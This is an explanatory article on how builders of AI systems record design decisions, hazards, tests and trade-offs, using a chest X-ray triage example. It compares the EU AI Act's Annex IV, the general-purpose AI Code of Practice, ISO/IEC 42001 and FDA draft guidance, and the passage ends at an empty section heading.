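# Documenting safety and reliability reasoning in AI design and development records

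## What a design and development record is

A design and development record consists of dated internal documents in which the people who build an AI system write down what they decided, why, and on what evidence. Most of the decisions that matter for safety concern failure, including what could go wrong, which safeguards to add, which tests count, and how many errors to accept. Engineers in older industries have kept such records for decades. American makers of medical devices, for example, have had to control and document their design work since 1997. According to Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a training presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US rule has followed an international standard since 2 February 2026. Under that standard, a company keeps a "design and development file" for each type or family of device. Tartal also cites a study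 which found that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary device recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. Design controls include reviews and tests as well as paperwork, so the figure does not show how many recalls the records alone might have prevented.

A hospital might use software that scores each new chest X-ray for signs of a collapsed lung and moves the likely cases to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every image, and the software only changes the order. Its main requirement is to miss at most 2% of the X-rays that really show a collapsed lung, where a miss is an image that stays in the ordinary queue. The design and development record should state why the team chose 2% over 1% or 5%, who agreed to it, and which patients' images the team tested the software on, because nobody could work these facts out from the finished software alone.

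### The usual parts

Names vary between companies, but a fairly complete record has these parts:

- Requirements: what the system must do, for whom and in what setting. The 2% limit goes here, along with the hospital and the patients it applies to.
- Hazard analysis: the ways the system could contribute to harm, and how likely and how severe the builders judged each to be.
- Decision entries: the options on the table, the choice, the reasons, a name and a date.
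- Data and training logs: where the images came from, who labelled them, which ones the team threw out, and the settings of each training run.
- Test protocols and results: the plan that the team wrote before the test and the numbers it got, bad ones included.
- Change log: what differs between versions, why, and which tests the team repeated.
- Sign-offs: who approved the release, when, and on the strength of which documents.

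They need not sit in one folder. The FDA's rule, for instance, allows a file that merely points to the records it relies on.

There is no settled minimum for what a record should contain. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comment on AI accountability, many commenters wanted developers to document design choices, system controls, training data and the test results of each version, according to NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024). One commenter, Audit AI, set the minimum at whatever it would take to retrain the model: the dataset, the architecture, the training schedule and the random seed. That list is demanding but leaves out the reasons for the design choices, so someone could rebuild the X-ray model from it without learning why its makers settled for 2%.

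Tartal gives an example of how the parts fit together. A firm wants a portable device and writes down a target weight of 3 lb ± 1 kg, then notices the mixed units and corrects the entry to 3 lb ± 1 lb. At a later review, the team realises that lifeguards and coast guard crews will carry the device along with other gear, so it adds a requirement that the device fit in a particular emergency bag. The team then checks that the device fits (verification, or "I made the device correctly") and gives loaded bags to working crews to find out whether the device is useful to them (validation, or "I made the correct device"). Someone examining the finished device could see that it is light and fits in a bag, but would need the written record to learn about the units mistake, the overlooked users and the reason for the bag requirement.

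For the X-ray system, verification would mean showing that it misses no more than 2% of collapsed lungs on a suitable test set. Validation would mean showing that radiologists get to patients with collapsed lungs sooner.

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed schemes for documenting AI and 22 empirical studies. They advise writing the documents while the work is going on, because facts about process, such as how people labelled the data or which reviews took place, can't be deduced from the system's components and may be very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

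### Cards, logs and code

People often mistake other documents for the design and development record. The most visible are model cards, which researchers first proposed in 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes them as short, readable documents that explain what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. A system card covers the whole product, not just the model, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. Both are written for outsiders, and developers usually publish them at release. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* "accompanies the release" of that model. Anthropic also summarizes its system cards in tables on its *Transparency Hub* (2026).

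A system card can be long and technical, but it differs from the record in its audience and in what it includes. Winecoff and Bogen distinguish documentation from transparency because a company can have complete internal files that no outsider sees, and what it publishes may leave out details from those files. A card for the X-ray system would probably state the miss rate, while the record would contain the other limits the team considered and its reasons for rejecting them.

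Runtime logs automatically record what a system did in use, such as which image it processed, what score it gave, when, and where it placed the image in the queue. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces a passage of the EU's AI Act that treats these logs separately from the documents about how a system was developed. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises work by Cobbe, Lee and Singh, who draw a similar distinction. They split an automated decision process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and work out which kind of record-keeping suits each stage. After an accident, people want both the logs and the design and development record, so that they can learn, for example, that the system gave an image a low score at two in the morning and left it where it was in the queue, and why the builders had set the cut-off above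 that score.

Source code is what the builders made. It shows a cut-off and its value, but normally not the reason for that value. Programmers sometimes give the reason in a comment, which then serves as a decision entry, but a manager or an auditor is unlikely to look for it there.

### Safety, reliability and hazard

Reliability is the probability that a system meets its requirements under stated conditions, over a stated number of uses or period of time. This definition follows ordinary engineering usage and is close to the one in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. "The system misses at most 2%" is therefore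 incomplete without stating which patients' images the figure covers, which machines produced them and what test was used.

The conditions are an important part of that definition. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied accidents for about forty years, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. She writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that the brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

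Reliability also differs from average accuracy. Suppose one AI agent always succeeds on the same half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both succeed half the time on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, so the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0. In the paper's tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

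Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and it is a property of a system in its setting. Leveson's stricter definition is the absence of accidents, but, as the textbook chapter *Safety* acknowledges, hardly any system can meet that standard, so engineers aim for an acceptably low risk instead. Somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable, and a later reader of the record will want to know who decided and on what grounds.

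A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an urgent X-ray waiting in the ordinary queue. This doesn't always cause an accident, because the radiologist may happen to open the X-ray five minutes later.

A system can be reliable but unsafe. Leveson's best-known example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced stray signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. The software treated these signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. Every component met its requirements, but the spacecraft crashed. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe, such as a chemical plant that makes its product very dependably while poisoning the neighbourhood. Safety also depends on where equipment is used. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun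 in an empty desert with firing the same gun in a crowded mall.

A system can also be safe when one of its components is unreliable. A gas tank with thicker walls bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse, so a thinner tank with a relief valve can be safer. Similarly, an X-ray model that missed far more than 2% could be part of a safe system if the hospital made sure that a radiologist read every ordinary-queue image soon enough for a patient with a collapsed lung. A model that flagged every image would meet the requirement because it would miss nothing, but it would leave the queue in its old order.

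Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". That seems right logically, but it is easy to rely on it too heavily. She allows an exception for systems whose only goal is safety, and the X-ray system comes close to this because its purpose is to get endangered patients seen sooner. A miss is therefore both a functional failure and a hazard, so the reliability figure supports much of the safety argument. However, the figure does not cover the possibility that a radiologist comes to trust the ordering and reads X-rays further back in the queue more slowly. Only a hazard analysis would identify that risk.

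Readers should also check what a document means by "safety". Rabanser and colleagues use the word narrowly, to mean how often an agent breaks its constraints and how bad the results are. They count safety as one dimension of reliability but leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

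### Why a trained model needs a fuller record

Ordinary software needs a record too. Leveson writes that virtually all the software-related accidents she has studied came from flawed requirements, and that in hundreds of cases she has not found one where programmers wrongly implemented a sound requirement. This is one expert's reading of accident reports, not a formal count, but if it is roughly right, examining the code will rarely reveal the cause. For the Ariane 5 rocket, engineers reused guidance software that had been safe on Ariane 4. The new rocket's flight path violated an assumption behind the software, and the launcher exploded.

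A patient reader can establish what conventional code will do, for example by finding the line that sends an image to the front of a queue under a given condition. A trained model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusted to fit examples. The chapter *Safety* adds that these models have no meaningful functional specification, so it can be unclear what "correct" means. NIST's *Measure*, part of its guidance on AI risk, lists new failure modes and an inherent dependence on training data and methods among the ways AI differs from traditional software.

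The explanation for a model's behaviour often lies in things people did before training began. If the doctors who labelled the X-rays marked small lung collapses as normal, the model will tend to miss them, and an engineer could study its weights for a long time without finding out why. One line in the data log about the labelling instructions would reveal the cause. Models that write out their reasoning still need such records because, as Pan and colleagues warn, the written steps can be unfaithful to the process that produced the answer.

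The evidence also becomes outdated faster. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim depends on measurements of the exact configuration in use, and that a team that changes any prompt, model, tool or workflow must document the change and retest whatever it affects. Without a change log, nobody can tell which earlier test results still apply.

### The readers

The people who wrote the record use it most. Months into a project, a team looks up what it has already settled and which hazards still lack a safeguard. A successor has the same questions but can't answer them from memory. Above all, a successor needs to know which options the team rejected and why, because an engineer who finds a slow, ugly check in the code and no reason for it may well delete it. Managers who approve a release have less time, so they need a short statement of the remaining risks, the evidence on each, and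 any objections colleagues raised.

One format will not serve all of a record's readers. Winecoff and Bogen mention the technical reports on the language models Llama 2 and GPT-4, which can exceed 50 dense pages. AI researchers value these reports, but readers without technical training may get little from them. A workable record therefore begins with summaries, followed by the original entries, which auditors can consult.

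An audit is an examination, by someone independent of the work, of whether claims or conduct meet stated criteria. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification of a specific claim, such as a training-compute figure, from evaluation, which covers any measurement or analysis of a system or of the organisation that runs it. (Device makers use "verification" differently.) The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own policies, according to *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO also recognises internal audits, audits by a customer or other interested party, and audits by outside bodies. A colleague from another department can therefore count as an auditor if they had no hand in the work. For the most capable AI systems, Brundage and colleagues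 want outside auditors with deep access to non-public information, because they think companies should not be "checking their own homework". Any auditor needs original documents with dates and names, and needs the criteria in writing, because nobody can check whether a team followed a test plan that was never written down.

A regulator checks the record against a particular rule and needs to find, without help, the passage that addresses each requirement. The accident investigator comes last and has the hardest job, because staff have left, the model has been updated several times, and everyone now knows what went wrong. The investigator has to establish which version was running on the day of the accident and separate what its builders knew when they approved it from what they have learned since.

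Someone may need to read the record long after the system has gone out of use. NTIA agreed that developers should keep their documentation throughout development and deployment and for some years afterward. Commenters proposed periods from three years after the end of use to at least seven.

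## What laws and standards say the record must contain

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal list of what builders must write down, and it will bind the makers of high-risk systems. A voluntary EU code covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary international standard covers all AI developers. American makers of medical devices have draft guidance on AI in addition to the binding design rules described above. The detailed lists mostly require the same facts, such as what data the team used and how it tested the system. They differ more in which decisions a company must justify.

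### Article 11 and Annex IV of the AI Act

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation before a system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Providers are the companies that develop such a system and put it on the market. High-risk systems include software for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and safety-related AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The documentation must be clear and complete enough for authorities to judge whether the system complies with the Act.

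The European Commission's *Annex IV* page reproduces the minimum contents under nine points. Point 2, on how the provider built the system, comes closest to a design and development record. It has eight parts:

- (a) the development steps, including any ready-made models or tools from other companies
- (b) the design specifications, with the reasons for the main choices
- (c) the architecture and the computing resources
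- (d) the data: where it came from and how the team selected, labelled and cleaned it
- (e) an assessment of the human oversight that the system needs
- (f) any changes planned in advance
- (g) the validation and testing procedures, with test logs and reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons"
- (h) the cybersecurity measures

Part (b) contains the Act's main requirement to give reasons. Providers must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", including assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. The X-ray team would have to state, for instance, that it assumed adult patients, and explain why its model scores each image without using the patient's earlier X-rays. Part (b) also covers what the system is designed to optimise for, how much the different parameters matter, and the expected quality of its output.

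The same part ends with "the decisions about any possible trade-off". This covers only trade-offs in the technical solutions that a provider adopts to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements concern risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the X-ray team accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses, it would have to record that. If it instead dropped a second round of labelling to release a month earlier, the firm could argue that this was a business decision outside the trade-off clause. The duty to explain key design choices might still cover it, but Annex IV does not define "key".

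A few other points call for judgement. Under point 4, the provider must explain why its performance metrics suit the system, so the X-ray team would have to justify measuring missed collapsed lungs rather than average accuracy. Under point 7, a provider that has not applied the official European standards must describe in detail what it did instead.

### How the Spanish supervisor reads the list

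*Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, goes through Annex IV phrase by phrase. It came out of a trial in which companies and regulators worked through the Act's requirements together. The guide has no legal force and predates the 2026 amendment to the Act, after which AESIA planned to revise it. It is still useful because it turns terse legal phrases into things an engineer could write down.

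Under the guide, providers should document their design choices by showing how the specifications follow from the intended purpose and explaining why they chose each metric and its range. They should also tie their assumptions about the input data to particular design decisions. In one example, the designers of a system that helps employers decide on promotions assume that words such as "good" and "efficient" in a written appraisal are positive signs, and the system assigns values to them. If the designers record that assumption, a reviewer can ask what happens to employees whose managers write very little. The guide also calls for a list of the experiments the team ran, the criteria for judging them, and their effect on the choice of model.

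AESIA lists five things to record about a trade-off: the requirements involved, why a compromise was necessary, how it affects the system's functions, how the team implemented it technically, and its consequences for the intended purpose. The agency's example is a system that grants public aid automatically. A false negative could deny aid to a family that qualifies, so the designers accept a slightly higher rate of false positives and document the adjustment.

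An entry of this kind for the X-ray system might describe a trade-off between accuracy and human oversight. At a cut-off score of 0.5, the model misses too many small lung collapses. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 brings the misses under 2% but raises the share of images at the front of the queue from 6% to 11%. Radiologists will see more false alarms and may take the flags less seriously. The team accepts this because leaving an urgent patient in the ordinary queue does more harm than giving a radiologist a few extra images to read first. Such an entry would cover all five of AESIA's items, but it would leave out who made the decision, when, and whether anybody had proposed 0.4, because neither Annex IV nor the guide lists those details for a trade-off.

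Some of the guide's readings go well beyond the text. For example, Annex IV requires the provider's name, but AESIA calls for the roles and qualifications of the people who built the system. Recording these details may still be good practice.

### Start dates and exceptions

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, no provider yet has a legal duty to hold an Annex IV file. The amendment did not change the contents of Annex IV.

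The duties will mostly not apply to systems already on the market when they start, until those systems' designs change significantly. If a firm has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model by then, it may keep selling identical units without new paperwork. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A firm could therefore release an X-ray system in July 2028 and need no Annex IV file as long as it left the design unchanged. This creates an odd incentive not to update a trained model, which its makers would normally want to improve. The lawmakers did not specify whether retraining on new images counts as a significant change, so a firm relying on this exception would need a good change log to show that it still qualifies.

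Small and medium-sized enterprises may supply the Annex IV elements "in a simplified manner", on a form the Commission must produce. In 2026 the European Union extended this option to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise. The outside assessors who check high-risk systems must accept the form. Companies that use it must still address every element of Annex IV, including the reasons for their design choices, so how much work it saves will depend on how the Commission drafts it.

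Makers of medical devices already prepare a technical file under device law, and Article 11 lets them combine it with the AI Act documentation in a single set of documents. They may get further relief, because by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. In those cases it can limit duties under the Act, including the documentation duty, provided that overall protection does not fall.

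How a firm describes a system's purpose can affect whether it must produce the file at all. Under the amended Act, AI counts as a safety component of a product if its failure would endanger health, but not if it serves solely for convenience or "service efficiency". Suppose a firm sold the X-ray software as one component of a larger imaging product and described it as a way to save radiologists' time. The firm might argue that a failure endangers nobody, because a missed image keeps the place in the queue it would have had without the software. That argument fails if radiologists have come to rely on the ordering. If the software were itself a medical device that needed an outside assessment, the Act would treat it as high-risk regardless of this argument.

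### Models bought from someone else

Many providers build on another company's general-purpose model and can't see how that company made it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by academics and bank staff, turns Annex IV and the Act's other high-risk requirements into questions for a development team. The paper finds that the Act doesn't give enough practical guidance and warns that a provider may be unable to get the technical information it has to document. The provider is still responsible for compliance. Using a downloadable model solves only part of this problem, because its weights are hard to interpret.

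Under the amended Article 25, the provider and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. AESIA recommends recording the exact version of a bought-in model, why the team chose it, its advantages, and what the team did about its drawbacks. A contract can get the provider facts that the supplier holds, but not reasons that the supplier never wrote down. If those reasons are missing, the provider can at best explain why it was willing to rely on the model.

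### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with these rules. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance another way. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

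The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, each divided into measures. The seventh requires signatories to write a Model Report before they release a model. The report goes to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI models.

Measure 7.1 mostly requires facts. The signatory describes the model's architecture, abilities, training method and data, past and likely uses, and differences between versions. It also explains how it intends the model to behave, including which principles take priority when they conflict, which topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything).

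Measure 7.2 is about reasons, and it goes further than anything in Annex IV. It has three parts:

1. The signatory gives "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", with the safety margins it has built in.
2. It states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
3. It describes how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

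The second part, which is the most unusual, requires a company to record what would undermine its safety argument. For example, a company that argues its model is acceptably safe because it can't carry out a cyberattack without specialist tools would have to list access to such tools. If the model then gains that access, Measure 7.6 obliges the company to update the report. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before the changed model goes on the market. Other grounds for an update include serious incidents, near misses and better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

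Samwald and colleagues also require each signatory to keep a general framework for managing risk, in which it justifies its criteria for acceptable risk. The company therefore has to defend both the limit and its claim that the model stays within it. If similar rules applied to the X-ray system, its makers would have to explain why a 2% miss rate is tolerable and show that the system achieves it.

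The timing rules also give priority to reasons. A signatory acting in good faith may submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but only if it immediately provides an interim report containing the reasons for proceeding under Measure 7.2 and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The model description and detailed evaluation results can follow.

Measure 10.1 covers the documents that stay inside the company until the AI Office requests them. The signatory has to draw up and keep current four detailed descriptions: of the model's architecture, of how the model fits into AI systems, of the evaluations and their results, and of the safety mitigations. It must also "keep track of" two further things:

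- the processes, measures and key decisions in its assessment and mitigation of systemic risk
- its justification for choosing a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, if it relies on that method to comply with the Code

The second list matters more for a design and development record, but the duty attached to it is looser. A company need not keep this information in one place and may wait to compile it until the AI Office requests it. That is sensible if the compiler is gathering dated entries from several teams, but much less reassuring if the compiler has to work out from old emails why someone made a decision two years earlier. The duty to keep reasons is also limited, since a company could fully comply with Measure 10.1 without explaining design choices unrelated to systemic risk.

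### ISO/IEC 42001 and the American draft guidance

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. Its control A.6.2.3 covers documentation of design and development. Cyberday, a company that sells compliance software, paraphrases the control on its *A.6.2.3* page as requiring documentation of every phase, with a trail back to the organisation's objectives, its documented requirements and its criteria for specifications. For the X-ray system, a reader should be able to trace the cut-off score back to the 2% limit, and that limit back to the hospital's aim of treating urgent patients sooner.

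That principle is useful, but it gives little guidance on what the record should contain. *Implementation of 42001*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides on the standard, notes that the controls for the AI life cycle place requirements on the process "but leave many details undefined". Two companies could both satisfy A.6.2.3 with very different records, and one of them might contain hardly any reasons. This is because linking a design choice to a requirement shows what the choice was for, but not why it was the best way to meet the requirement.

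The standard has nevertheless spread widely. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024) is identical to the international text, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition of a version adopted by CEN, the European standards body. Under the EU's AI Act, following a standard creates a legal presumption that a system complies only if the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose. CEN's adoption alone therefore gives a company that follows the standard no special status under the Act.

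In the United States, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what to include in an application to market a device that uses AI. The agency issued it on 7 January 2025 as a draft for public comment, marked "Not for Implementation". Even a final version would not be binding, so manufacturers could take another approach if it satisfied the underlying law. The word "should" in such a document means a recommendation.

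The FDA's draft guidance has sections on the device description, the user interface and labelling, risk assessment, data management, model description and development, validation, performance monitoring, cybersecurity and a public summary. An appendix lists the recommended documentation in a table. The FDA also wants evidence on whether a device benefits different groups of patients similarly, for example by age, sex and ethnicity. The agency says the draft does not list everything manufacturers may need to document, and refers them to its general guidance on device software.

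An application of this kind contains a selection from the company's files for a regulator to review. An American maker of the X-ray system would still have to keep the legally required design and development file, and could use the draft to work out which AI-specific material the FDA would probably want to see.

### The requirements compared

The table compares the two EU texts with the headings of the FDA draft. Numbers refer to points of Annex IV and measures of the Code. A dash means the draft has no separate section on the subject, though another section may cover it. ISO/IEC 42001 has no column because A.6.2.3 requires a documentation trail but does not list what it must contain.

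| Item | AI Act, Annex IV | Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | FDA draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose (1a) | Past and expected uses (7.1) | Device description |
| Design choices | Key choices and their rationale (2b) | Architecture and training (7.1); key decisions about systemic risk (10.1) | Model description and development |
| Assumptions | Assumptions behind key choices (2b) | Conditions that would undo the justification (7.2); assumptions about use (7.3) | – |
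| Trade-offs | Those made to meet the Act's requirements (2b) | Not listed | – |
| Data | Origin, selection, labelling, cleaning (2d) | High-level description of training data (7.1) | Data management |
| Hazards | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk (3) | Systemic risks and their analysis (7.3) | Risk assessment |
| Tests | Procedures, metrics, signed and dated reports (2g) | Evaluation methods and results (7.3, 10.1) | Validation |
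| Residual risk | Covered through the risk management system (5) | Detailed justification that risks are acceptable (7.2) | – |
| Changes | Planned changes (2f); relevant changes over the system's life (6) | Dated changelog with reasons (7.6) | – |
| Approvals | Signed test reports (2g); declaration of conformity (8) | How the company decided to proceed (7.2) | – |

Annex IV mainly requires a provider to explain why it built the system as it did, while the Code mainly requires a signatory to explain why it thinks the result is safe enough to release. They differ partly because Annex IV covers systems with a stated purpose, while the Code covers models that other people will put to uses the developer can only partly foresee. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every hospital, bank and school that might use its model, so it makes sense for the developer to record the conditions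 under which its safety argument would fail.

Annex IV and the Code differ most on residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place. Annex IV covers it only indirectly, through a description of the risk management that Article 9 requires. Under Article 9 the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the annex does not separately require an argument for that judgement. An X-ray firm could describe its risk management process at length and say little about why missing one collapsed lung in fifty is tolerable. An authority might well reject such a file as insufficient, but the firm would have to work that out for itself, whereas the Code explicitly requires signatories to justify accepting the remaining risk.

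The rules on approvals have a similar gap. Annex IV requires signed test reports, which identify who takes responsibility for the results but not who looked at them and decided to sell the system. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires an account of how the company reached its decision, but does not specifically require a record of objections from staff.

Neither EU text expressly requires a provider to record the options it rejected. It is hard to give a good rationale without mentioning an alternative, but a provider could satisfy the wording by describing only the merits of what it chose. The Spanish guide does better in one example, about an insulin pump that uses AI to set the dose. The designers name blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar as the most important inputs, and say they ruled out blood oxygen because it is difficult to measure and inaccurate.

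## Recording a decision and the reasons for it

The insulin-pump designers in the Spanish guide wrote down why they ruled out blood oxygen as an input. Engineers call such reasons the rationale for a decision, which includes the options the team considered, the criteria it used to compare them, its assumptions and its evidence. A decision entry records the rejected input and the reason for rejecting it, which a description of the finished pump would leave out. An engineer who later gets a better blood-oxygen sensor can then see that the old reason no longer holds.

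If the reasons for a decision aren't recorded, a successor may delete a safeguard that looks pointless. Blindly accepting unexplained decisions also does damage. According to Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a team that does this too often becomes afraid to change anything.

### From issue maps to decision records

According to *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1996), the design theorist Horst Rittel was the first to call for systematic records of design reasoning. Rittel believed that no objective criteria can settle design disputes, so designers must use judgement. In 1970 he and Werner Kunz published a method called issue-based information systems, or IBIS. Designers write each question as an issue, list the possible answers as positions, and attach arguments for and against each position. The decision to accept or reject the positions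 is called the resolution. For the X-ray system, an issue might be what to do with an image that the model cannot score, and the positions might be to move it to the front of the queue or to leave it where it is.

During the 1970s, organisations including the United Nations and the West German parliament tried IBIS, but none of the projects got past the pilot stage. Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, found two gaps in the method. It couldn't show that the answer to one question depended on the answer to another, and it ignored questions that nobody debated. The second gap matters a good deal for AI, where a default setting that nobody discussed can affect the results as much as one the team argued over at length. McCall's replacement method counted every design question as an issue and linked issues by their influence on each other.

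This helped, but people still found the work hard to keep up. A physician used McCall's method and software to write the equivalent of 500 pages on health policy in 11 weeks, but in that case the record was itself the product. For people designing something else, the effort often outweighed the immediate benefit. Architecture students at the University of Colorado recorded their reasons well but stopped when they began drawing actual buildings. Fischer and colleagues concluded that designers need to record their reasons as part of making things.

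MacLean and colleagues introduced a simpler notation, questions-options-criteria (QOC). Designers draw a line from each option to each relevant criterion, solid if the option meets it and dotted if it does not. Applying the same criteria to every option makes it harder to list only the chosen option's merits. Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, tried QOC with about twelve software designers from one company. After about twenty minutes of training, the group had fifteen minutes to sketch a safety device for a gas jet. They spent 31% of their discussion on the notation itself, such as whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Eight months later, none of the designers who gave further feedback had used QOC again. This is weak evidence against QOC, because the training was very short and the designers' managers had not asked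 them to use it, but it fits the earlier experience with IBIS.

Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, preferred ordinary engineering documents to diagrams of arguments. They argued that no software project proceeds rationally from requirements to finished code, because clients don't know exactly what they want, important facts emerge late, and designers bring favourite ideas with them. They advised designers to "fake it" by writing the documents that a rational process would have produced, much as mathematicians publish a polished proof instead of their first attempt. They also advised recording every alternative the designers had considered, with the reasons for considering and rejecting it, although a perfectly rational process would not need such a record.

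Many software teams now use architecture decision records, a format that Michael Nygard introduced in a 2011 Cognitect article. Each record is a text file of one or two pages that covers a single decision. It gives a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. Nygard's format has no separate section for rejected options. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), on Martin Fowler's website, recommends listing all the serious alternatives with their pros and cons, the team's confidence in its choice, and the changes that should lead the team to reconsider. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded.

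### A complete entry for the cut-off score

A good entry records the question, the options, the criteria, the evidence, the assumptions, the choice, the remaining risk, who decided and when, and what would reopen the decision. Research on safety arguments supports several of these. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in a safety argument. Their criteria include the rationale for dismissing a doubt, the underlying assumptions, the risk left after any fix, and the events that should prompt another review. They also want teams to keep challenges and the replies to them, because an auditor can learn as much from a rejected argument as from an accepted one. Gohar and colleagues applied their cards to two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

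For the X-ray team's cut-off score, a one-line entry might read:

> 12 March 2026: set cut-off to 0.3.

The complete entry might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Above what score should the software move an X-ray to the front of the queue? |
| Options | 0.5 (the default in the team's software), 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Criteria | Miss at most 2% of collapsed lungs. Among the cut-offs that achieve this, choose the one that sends the fewest images to the front. |
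| Evidence | Results on 2,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, and on a month of the hospital's ordinary X-rays, about 400 a day |
| Assumptions | The patients are adults. The images come from the radiology department's fixed machines. Radiologists can promptly read up to 50 flagged images a day (two radiologists gave this estimate, but nobody has measured it). |
| Choice | 0.3 |
| Remaining risk | About 13 in every 1,000 collapsed lungs will still wait in the ordinary queue. Radiologists will see more false alarms and may take the flags less seriously. |
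| Who and when | Clara Weiss, clinical safety lead, decided on 12 March 2026. Tom Hale, a radiologist, preferred 0.4 because it would cause fewer false alarms. |
| Reopen if | The software flags more than 50 images a day for a week, the hospital starts using portable machines, the team retrains the model, or the final test shows more than 2% of collapsed lungs missed. |

The team would attach the figures for each option:

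| Cut-off | Missed, out of 2,000 collapsed lungs | Miss rate | Images sent to the front | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 4.8% | 6% | 24 |
| 0.4 | 54 | 2.7% | 8% | 32 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 1.3% | 11% | 44 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 0.9% | 19% | 76 |

Only the complete entry answers these questions:

- Did anyone consider 0.4, and why did the team reject it?
- How many more collapsed lungs would a cut-off of 0.2 have caught, and at what cost?
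- Which patients and machines do the figures cover?
- Which assumption has nobody tested?
- Who accepted the remaining risk, and who disagreed?
- Does the decision still hold if the hospital buys a portable X-ray machine?

Suppose that a new manager takes over a year later, hears complaints about false alarms and proposes raising the cut-off to 0.4. If the manager has only the one-line entry, this looks like a small adjustment. The complete entry shows that the change would roughly double the misses and break the 2% limit. It also shows that the team rejected 0.2, which would have caught eight more of the 2,000 collapsed lungs, largely because it believed that radiologists could not keep up with 76 flagged images a day. If radiologists can read 80 a day, the case for 0.3 is much weaker.

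Few decisions need a detailed record. Fischer and colleagues consider a complete account of design reasoning neither possible nor desirable, because designers make some choices unconsciously and writing everything down would take too much time away from designing. Cognitect limits its records to decisions that significantly affect a system's structure, qualities or construction. For safety, a sensible rule is to write a full entry whenever a different choice could make a hazard more likely or more severe, and a single line otherwise.

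### Experiments on recorded reasons

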